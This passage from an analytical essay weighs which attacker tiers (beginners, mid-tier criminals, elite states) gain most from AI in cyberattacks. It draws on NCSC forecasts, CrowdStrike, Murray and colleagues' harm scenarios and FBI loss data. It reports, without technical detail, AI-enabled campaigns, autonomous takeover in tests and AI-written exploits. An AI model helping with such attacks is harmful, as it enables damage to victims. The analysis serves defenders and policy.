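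A month later, the NCSC called the Zero Energy results "a major step change" in the title of a post. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the NCSC's judgement that open models will likely reach comparable capability during 2027. That weakens the argument made in 2024 and 2025 that only rich states could use AI for advanced work, although states would still have more money to run agents and more experience of staying hidden. The NCSC also warned that any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date. The same must be true of parts of its own May 2025 assessment.

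### Which forecasts came true

| Year | Forecast | NCSC's term | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Unresolved, because nobody has isolated AI's effect |
| 2024 | Only attackers with good data, expertise and money will manage sophisticated uses | Highly likely | Wrong about data, doubtful about money |
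| 2024 | Capable groups will sell AI-enabled tools | Almost certain | Came true, though many of the products were poor |
| 2025 | Flaw-finding and exploit-writing will be AI's most significant cyber development | Highly likely | On course |
| 2025 | Skilled criminals will turn to AI-enabled penetration-testing tools | Highly likely | Came true with Artex and similar frameworks |
| 2025 | Somebody will develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Happened in tests, disputable in real attacks |

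The NCSC was right in 2024 that attackers would mainly use AI to improve their existing methods. HSToday reports that the NCSC's 2025 review reached the same conclusion and described Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean operators using language models for reconnaissance and evading detection. However, the NCSC was assessing its own forecast, so the review isn't independent evidence that the forecast was right.

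Its mistake about data is more relevant to who gains. In 2025, the operators of GTG-1002 and the lone extortionist GTG-2002 ran large campaigns with Anthropic's commercial model, so they did not need their own training data. In May 2025, the NCSC expected AI to improve zero-day discovery for skilled attackers who could adapt models or build their own. A group that included two undergraduates has since used Claude to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

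The forecast about full automation is harder to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy without human help, but no security team was watching. The most automated real attacks used familiar weaknesses, so the NCSC could reasonably say that they weren't "advanced". Even if they were, that wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 25–35% probability should happen about three times in ten. But in all these cases, users of AI needed less data or expertise than the NCSC had expected. A few cases can't establish a bias, but they are a reason to suspect that less-resourced attackers will gain sooner than the official forecasts imply.

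The forecasts to 2028 will be poor tests of who gains most. States already use AI, so "routine" use by 2028 would be no surprise, and it would not show how much AI had added to their capability. A ransomware group could make the forecast about infrastructure come true with malware that needed AI for only a few lines of code.

### CrowdStrike, CSIS and the Five Eyes

CrowdStrike makes the most direct statement that mid-tier attackers gain most from AI. In an assessment quoted by CSIS, it judges that moderately resourced attackers are "highly likely to benefit the most from using AI in their operations". The examples are North Korea and Akira, a ransomware group that has hit more than 250 organisations. Akira was already well established, so it is not an example of a beginner becoming more capable. CSIS concludes that AI narrows the gap between mid-tier and elite operators.

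CSIS's most detailed case, North Korea's remote IT workers, fits that claim less well. AI helps these workers hold three or four jobs at once, and some of them could not write basic code without help. AI therefore makes beginners more skilled and also lets a state do more work, so supporters of any of the three rival claims could cite this case.

CrowdStrike has also given a different account of who gained from AI. The foreword to its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says AI has "elevated less sophisticated threat actors and amplified the most advanced ones", but doesn't mention those in the middle. The accounts are compatible if everyone gained and the middle gained most, but the foreword offers no support for that ranking.

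The same foreword reports that AI-enabled adversaries increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. How to interpret that figure depends on which groups CrowdStrike counted. If 10 groups used AI in 2024 and 19 did in 2025, and each made 20 attacks a year, attacks by AI users would rise by 90% with no group attacking more often. CrowdStrike also writes that most adversaries who adopted AI increased their attack volume. This would be better evidence if CrowdStrike compared them with similar groups that had not adopted AI.

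In June 2026 the leaders of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and would transform attack and defence within months. They gave no probabilities and did not rank attackers. Lower barriers suggest gains for beginners, but the agencies also expected more speed, scale and sophistication, which could help any attacker. They advised company executives to patch faster, replace old systems and limit access, regardless of who the attacker was.

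### Experts who see less change, or more for states

CSIS calls the change more incremental than the headlines suggest, because attackers mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods. Constantin reports from the NCSC's 2026 review that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, valid accounts or remote services, which seems to support this view. But these categories are broad enough to include an attack that used AI to find a zero-day in a public-facing application, so the figure can't show that AI added little.

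Security practitioners disagree about who gains most from AI. The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, quotes Joshua Marpet of Finite State, who thinks a small model that writes a moving email is more useful to a criminal than a new zero-day costing $10,000. Anyone can run a small model, so on this view beginners benefit most. Marpet also estimates that a high-end private system for running open models costs about $120,000. Two ransoms at the 2025 median would almost cover that, and at the 2025 payment rate a gang would need about seven victims to collect two. An established group could therefore afford a system that a beginner could not.

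Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in the same article that discovering flaws "was never the hard part" for infrastructure, because operators leave known flaws unpatched for fear that a patch will stop a vital service. If a water company takes 300 days to install a patch, an attacker who writes an exploit in six hours instead of 20 days gains only 7% more time to use it. The same speed-up almost tripled the attacker's time against the victim in the earlier example, who patched after 30 days. Faster exploit-writing therefore helps attackers least against the organisations that are slowest to patch, which both criminals and states could already attack with old exploits.

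The NCSC comes closest to the view that states gain most, although it judges who is best placed rather than who gains most. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, thinks AI suits attack better than defence because an attacker gets a clear signal of success, such as an exploit that works. Defenders often get no such signal. Neither does a spy who wants to stay hidden, since the lack of a reaction may mean that nobody has noticed the intrusion or that someone is quietly watching it. By Chismon's reasoning, AI should help more with breaking in than with staying hidden, which would limit what spies gain and favour criminals who need only a few hours inside.

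### How much weight these judgements deserve

Agencies have evidence that nobody else can see. The British minister Pat McFadden described the 2025 report as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. The NCSC combined classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, but published its conclusions without the evidence for each. Access to classified intelligence matters most for judging elite states, whose operations rarely become public, and is a good reason to take the NCSC's view of China seriously. But outsiders cannot check whether a particular judgement came from an intercepted message or from a company report they have already read.

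The cases an agency handles can also skew its judgement. Between September 2025 and August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Staff who spend their time on the most serious cases will see established gangs and states more often than beginners whose attacks failed.

Agreement between experts adds less than it seems to when they rely on the same evidence. If the errors of *k* experts have an average correlation ρ with one another, their average judgement is about as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

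*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The six agencies behind the Five Eyes warning share threat information and describe their partnership as "deep and transparent". If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their joint judgement is worth as much as 1.2 independent opinions. CSIS takes its ranking from CrowdStrike, so the two are close to a single source for the claim that actors in the middle gain most.

Experts who agree on the facts can also disagree about who gains most because they measure gain differently. In the earlier five-step example, the beginner had the largest relative uplift, the mid-tier group had the largest absolute uplift, and the elite team gained most from running more operations. Neither CSIS's quotation from CrowdStrike nor the NCSC's phrase "best placed" specifies a measure. Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by asking experts to estimate defined quantities, such as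 attempts per year.

### What would count against the mid-tier claims

CSIS's argument that mid-tier groups gain more than beginners depends on AI making mistakes that only a competent person will catch. In RAND's later tests, agents solved every challenge with almost no human help, which suggests that this is already less true for some technical work. CrowdStrike's ranking may have been right for 2025 but may not hold in 2027. A trial could test the ranking by giving the same agent to novices, mid-level attackers and experts. If the novices gained the most percentage points on complete attacks, mid-level attackers would not be gaining most by that measure.

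The claim that beginners reach mid-level capability would be weaker if investigators kept finding that the people behind successful Artex attacks had years of experience. It would also be weaker if beginners with agents did no better than beginners with rented ransomware, or if they broke into many networks but rarely collected a ransom.

Showing that mid-level groups are approaching the elite requires evidence about harder targets. If Akira doubled its victims after adopting AI, but the new victims were as poorly defended as the old ones and noticed the intrusion just as quickly, it would have gained a great deal without getting any closer to an elite service. Investigators could test the claim by following groups active before 2025 and recording how well defended each victim was and how long the intruders went unnoticed. They should also exclude newcomers to the middle level, so that a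 beginner's rise isn't counted as an improvement by the groups already there.

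## Adding up harm across many weak attackers and a few strong ones

Even a perfect measurement of how much AI helps each tier would not tell us which tier's gains hurt victims most. To compare tiers, an assessor can apply the earlier formula for expected harm to each one and add up the results:

total expected harm = sum over tiers of (attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success)

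The figures below are invented.

| Tier | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Harm per year without AI | AI multiplies harm by | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | $50,000 | $50 million | 3 | $100 million |
| Mid-tier groups | 500 | 20 | 5% | $1 million | $500 million | 2 | $500 million |
| Elite operators | 20 | 5 | 50% | $20 million | $1 billion | 1.2 | $200 million |

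Beginners have the largest relative uplift but add the least harm. The mid-tier groups add the most harm, and the harm beginners add would have to grow 11-fold to match theirs.

In the table, all attackers stay in their original tiers. If AI instead raised 100 of the 10,000 beginners to the middle level, those 100 people would do $100 million of harm a year. In the table, AI adds the same amount by tripling the harm from all the beginners.

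It also leaves out disasters. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an elite attack that does $50 billion of damage, and AI raises the chance to 7%. The expected annual harm from such attacks rises from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. That extra $1 billion brings the total harm AI adds through the elite tier to $1.2 billion, which reverses the ranking. A rise from 5% to 5.6% would be enough to make the elite tier equal to the middle tier.

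We could hardly detect such a change from experience. If the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack is 5%, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is 36%, and if the yearly chance is 7%, it is 23%. The ordinary rows are uncertain too, because each is the product of four quantities. If each quantity is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of four. The $500 million for the middle could then easily be $125 million or $2 billion.

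### Nine scenarios with estimates from experts

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues tried to replace invented numbers like these with estimates. They built nine scenarios, each with one kind of attacker, target and method, and estimated how the best AI models of late 2025 would change the harm from each.

| RAND level | Scenario | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then altering a company's invoices | Largest relative rise in harm |
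| OC2 | Stealing data with bought passwords | More harm, mostly from more attacks |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | More harm |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's website with traffic | More harm |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | More harm, more attackers |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Less harm |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | More harm |
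| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company | More harm |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Less harm, fewer attacks |

The researchers linked AI models' abilities to harm using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. They used Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how many groups would attempt the attack, and how likely each step would be to succeed, if attackers had a model that could do every task up to a given one. For a new model, they use its score to find the hardest task it can do and put the experts' answers for that task into the formula. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, so a computer could draw values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

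Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Each gave 50 estimates, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the small-firm scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of numbers and dollar amounts were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a rise in total harm that could be more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low, and there is no reason to expect the same error for every tier.

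To measure how AI changes the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues use this ratio:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

If 10 groups that each made 200 attacks a year became 12 groups that each made 250, the volume uplift would be 3,000 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5. The estimates were highest for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft, which somewhat supports the claim about beginners. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any scenario. The simulated experts thought that extra attacks would attract the police and require more servers. If they are right, AI raises the number of operations per attacker by less than its advocates expect.

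Comparisons between tiers are less reliable than they appear in the table, because the study has only one OC1 scenario and one OC5 scenario, and they involve different attacks on different victims. Language models are good at writing emails, so the large uplift for OC1 may come from the choice of phishing rather than the attacker's lack of skill. Neither benchmark tests phishing, so the estimators had to guess how persuasive a model is from its hacking scores. A study that used the same attack at all five levels would separate the effect of the attacker's level from the effect of the method.

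### Why espionage appeared to fall

For OC5 espionage, all four quantities fell with late-2025 AI, including the number of attackers and their attempts. Murray and colleagues give two reasons, the first being that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead operators and slow them down, although the experts acknowledged that attackers this capable could limit the problem. The second is that small reductions compound, so if each of the four quantities falls by 10%, harm falls by 34%.

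The second reason is that the baseline estimates had wide, lopsided ranges, while the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ones. Suppose the most likely number of operations without AI is 10, but a small chance of a much higher number brings the average to 20. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 12, with a narrow, symmetrical range around it, the average with AI is also 12. The model then calculates a 40% fall in the average, even though the expert estimated a 20% rise in the most likely number.

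An elite service could also stop using AI if it found it unhelpful, so its uplift should rarely stay much below 1. The fall probably means that 2025 models gave roughly no uplift and an artefact pushed the estimate below 1. The same two problems affected the estimate for ransomware against large firms.

### What has changed since October 2025

The study's last simulations date from October 2025, the month before Anthropic published its account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. At that time, the best models solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report that the best Cybench score had reached about 93% by July 2026. They rejected the benchmark as now too easy to be useful.

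Murray and colleagues also estimated harm for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. This setting is now closer to current AI than the 2025 setting, at least for the parts of the model that depend on Cybench. It gives significantly higher total harm, and more attackers target the major electricity company relative to the regional one. The simulated experts had said that 2025 models could not yet help meaningfully with the sophisticated exploits needed to attack the major company. Mythos Preview has since written working exploits for every major operating system, so the old estimates for OC4 are probably too low. The chance of successful espionage stayed about the same even with the hypothetical AI, but neither benchmark measures the ability to stay hidden, which espionage requires.

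The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. I would not use the 2025 setting's ranking of tiers either.

### A model with almost nothing at the top

Anterola and colleagues built a newer model with the same formula. They start from the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divide this among five attacker tiers adapted from RAND's, from lowest to highest: $120 billion, $140 billion, $150 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion. They calculate that harm would rise by $67.9 billion a year if the public could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The top two tiers would account for only about $0.25 billion of that increase.

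This result is weaker evidence against the claim that states gain most than it looks, because it is close to an assumption. Anterola and colleagues assume that such a model does not materially help state-level operations, which need rare access and long-term stealth, and that most newcomers who attempt elite attacks with AI will fail. If AI instead raised the harm from the top two tiers by 20%, it would add $18 billion in harm. They describe all these values as their own and chose them to add up to $500 billion.

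Some of the values also don't match past attacks well. The baseline includes six successful disruptions of critical infrastructure a year at $3 billion each, and slightly more than one national-scale attack a year at $10 billion. NotPetya did damage of that size in 2017, but nothing in the public record suggests that attacks that damaging happen every year.

The number for elite attackers, though very uncertain, matters for policy because it affects how much harm remains after a model is restricted. Suppose a company restricts a model so well that the three lower tiers get no use from it, but states obtain it anyway. On the published figures, the added harm falls from $67.9 billion to $0.25 billion. If the model instead gives the top two tiers a 20% uplift, $18 billion of added harm remains.

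### Rare, huge losses

When a few extreme events cause most of the damage, an average from ordinary years is a bad guide to future losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, explains that insurers facing such losses must hold much more capital, even if the expected loss is the same. Murray and colleagues suspect that the damage per cyberattack follows this pattern. They asked experts for a likely value and a range around it, which captures extremes poorly, and they suggest modelling the worst cases separately. Decision-makers might also prefer to know the chance that losses exceed some amount.

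*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates how much AI could increase the harm from worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. It identifies the main obstacle to building such worms as developing an exploit that spreads without any action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. In a pilot survey, security experts and skilled forecasters estimated what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

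The survey's sample was small, so the multiples are rough, but it still suggests that the invented example may assign the disaster to the wrong group of attackers. If AI adds two percentage points to the chance of a $50 billion attack by a mid-tier group instead of an elite one, it adds $1.5 billion of expected harm through mid-tier groups and only $200 million through elite ones.

Harm depends on attackers' willingness as well as their ability. The states in the OC4 scenarios want to cause a blackout that is serious but not bad enough to provoke full retaliation. Such a state may already be able to do more damage than it chooses to, and a better model would not change that choice. Mid-tier attackers who gain an elite exploit have less experience controlling one than states do, and some have less to lose.

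Past attacks can also barely help in estimating the chance of a disaster far outside experience. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers an American power blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. In the larger of the two electricity scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, about a million customers lose power. Neither the record nor their nine scenarios therefore covers the event that matters most to whether elite attackers dominate total harm.

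### Many victims with the same flaw

The formula adds up attacks as if each were a separate event. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a breach that costs $10 million. If the breaches are independent, about ten companies are breached each year, and almost never more than 25. If all 1,000 depend on the same program and an attacker has a 1% chance a year of finding a flaw in it, there are usually no losses, but in one year out of a hundred they total $10 billion. Expected harm is $100 million a year in both cases.

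In practice the second case is probably worse on average too. A thousand companies that need help in the same week will compete for the same investigators and replacement equipment. If that doubles the cost to each company, expected harm doubles to $200 million.

AI could make shared failures more common, because attackers who use the same model may find the same flaw at about the same time. In the trial with penetration testers, nearly all the AI users who succeeded got in the same way. The harm would then depend largely on whether defenders find and fix the flaw first.

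### What criminals earn and what victims lose

Criminals' difficulty in turning break-ins into money limits their income more than it limits the harm. In the scenario of ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly harm without AI as follows:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

About $650,000 of the loss per success is the victim's cost of recovery, including lost working time. Another $165,000 is ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Victims as a whole therefore lose about five times what the criminals collect.

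Now suppose AI lets the same groups complete 50% more attacks while total ransom payments stay flat, roughly as happened with all ransomware in 2025. Harm would still rise by about 40%, because every new victim has to rebuild its systems. An assessor who measured uplift by criminal profits would miss this increase.

In the long run, low profits should limit the number of attackers. By the study's estimates, each member of a ten-person group makes around $150,000 a year after costs. If twice as many groups shared the same total income, some members would earn more in legal work. The human experts also doubted that technical skill was the main obstacle to joining the business. One barrier they named was the one-bitcoin deposit that LockBit had asked of new affiliates. Some expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code, but others replied that newcomers would lack a reputation.

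Victims' finances also limit the size of each ransom. Several human experts pointed out that criminals already base their demands on what a company can afford, and that asking for more may put it out of business. A dissenting view was that AI could help attackers find more damaging data or make nastier threats, for example against hospital patients.

### If defenders respond

Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay constant because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This simplification is reasonable over a few months but doubtful over several years.

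Better defences could change the ranking of the groups as well as the total harm. In the invented example, suppose defenders respond after AI has had its effect, halving the success rates of beginners and mid-tier groups but reducing the elite rate by only a tenth. Compared with the world before AI, beginners would then add $25 million of harm, mid-tier groups nothing and the elite $80 million, so the elite would rank first even without a disaster.

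Britain is already paying for defences of this kind. Martin reports that the government planned a four-week trial of AI systems that look for weaknesses in its own networks, then extended it after finding hundreds of possible problems, some critical. The government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will search critical infrastructure and the wider economy for flaws, and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can change them, but warns that they will have to invest to benefit from it.

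That investment is part of the cost of cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues include about $100 billion of defence spending in their $500 billion total. If companies spent another $20 billion and stopped every additional AI-assisted attack, victims would lose no more than before, but the total would rise by 4%.

### Harm without a price

The formula needs a dollar value for each success, and nobody has a good one for espionage. The target in the OC5 scenario holds missile and aircraft designs. Stealing them could cause almost no damage if the thief never uses them, or the damage could appear years later in a war. Even when a company discovers a theft, it may not know exactly what the intruders took or who will benefit. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out stolen intellectual property and harm to national security for this reason.

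Leaving out the harm from espionage counts it as zero, which favours the conclusion that criminals matter most. Suppose AI lets elite services complete 100 more espionage operations a year. If each does $1 million of harm, they add $100 million, far less than the $500 million from the middle tier in the invented example. At $5 million each they match the middle tier, and at $50 million each they add ten times as much. The ranking therefore depends on a dollar figure for each operation that the assessor has to make up.

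An assessment could report espionage separately, for example as the number of ministries entered or the months an intruder stayed inside. A government could then decide how much ransomware damage it would accept to prevent one such intrusion. That is a political judgement, and putting a dollar value on espionage involves the same judgement but hides it.

Some criminal harm is also hard to measure in money. When a hospital postpones treatment because of an attack, its recovery bill does not include the harm to patients' health. A stolen therapy record may hurt someone who never loses money. Murray and colleagues accept that attacks can also cause psychological injury and even death.

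### What recorded losses show

Americans reported $20.877 billion in online crime losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85% of the total. Investment scams caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion, according to IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints. Data breaches at organisations accounted for $435 million, and ransomware was not among the ten costliest types of crime.

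These records sort losses by crime, not by attacker, so they don't show how much harm each tier of attacker causes. A large scam operation can have far more staff and money than a small hacking group, so even though much online fraud requires little hacking, low-skill criminals may not do most of the damage. The records include hardly any espionage, because government ministries don't report stolen secrets through consumer complaints. The figures also cover only what victims choose to report, as CyberScoop points out.

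Tom's Hardware reports that the FBI connected $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI, including scams that used cloned voices and fake videos. That is about 4% of the total, but it is not an estimate of how much AI added to the losses. Some of those victims would have lost their money to an ordinary phone call anyway, and the figure leaves out losses where nobody noticed that the criminals had used AI.

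Lukosiute and colleagues avoid some of the under-reporting by using surveys that ask people and businesses whether they have been victims. They estimate direct losses to individuals at about $200 billion a year and losses and response costs to businesses at another $200 billion, besides spending on defence. Their 90% interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased cybercrime by only 2%, it would add $10 billion, but no existing data could reveal a change that small. The FBI's figure alone rose by about 26% in a year.

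An assessor using the same estimate could easily apply uplift to the wrong base. The $500 billion includes investment scams and antivirus subscriptions as well as break-ins. If intrusions accounted for $100 billion of the total and AI made them 20% more damaging, the added harm would be $20 billion. Applying the 20% to the full $500 billion would wrongly give $100 billion.

Insurance claims give a narrower but more detailed picture. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) uses the insurer's claims from January 2024 to June 2026, mostly from companies with large revenues. The insurer writes in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* that the most striking AI attacks of the first half of 2026 did not appear in its claims. Losses still came largely from phishing and other human mistakes, which AI was making easier to exploit. This is consistent with AI mostly adding to ordinary crime. But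 the claims end before criminals began using Artex, and they come from insured companies, so they miss most beginners' victims and nearly all espionage.

Because loss totals are so noisy, Lukosiute and colleagues recommend watching for changes in what attackers do, such as using AI-written code in malware, discussing AI tools on criminal forums and hiring more or fewer people for fraud operations. If a scam business kept its income with half as many employees, that would reveal a gain from AI that loss totals could not show.
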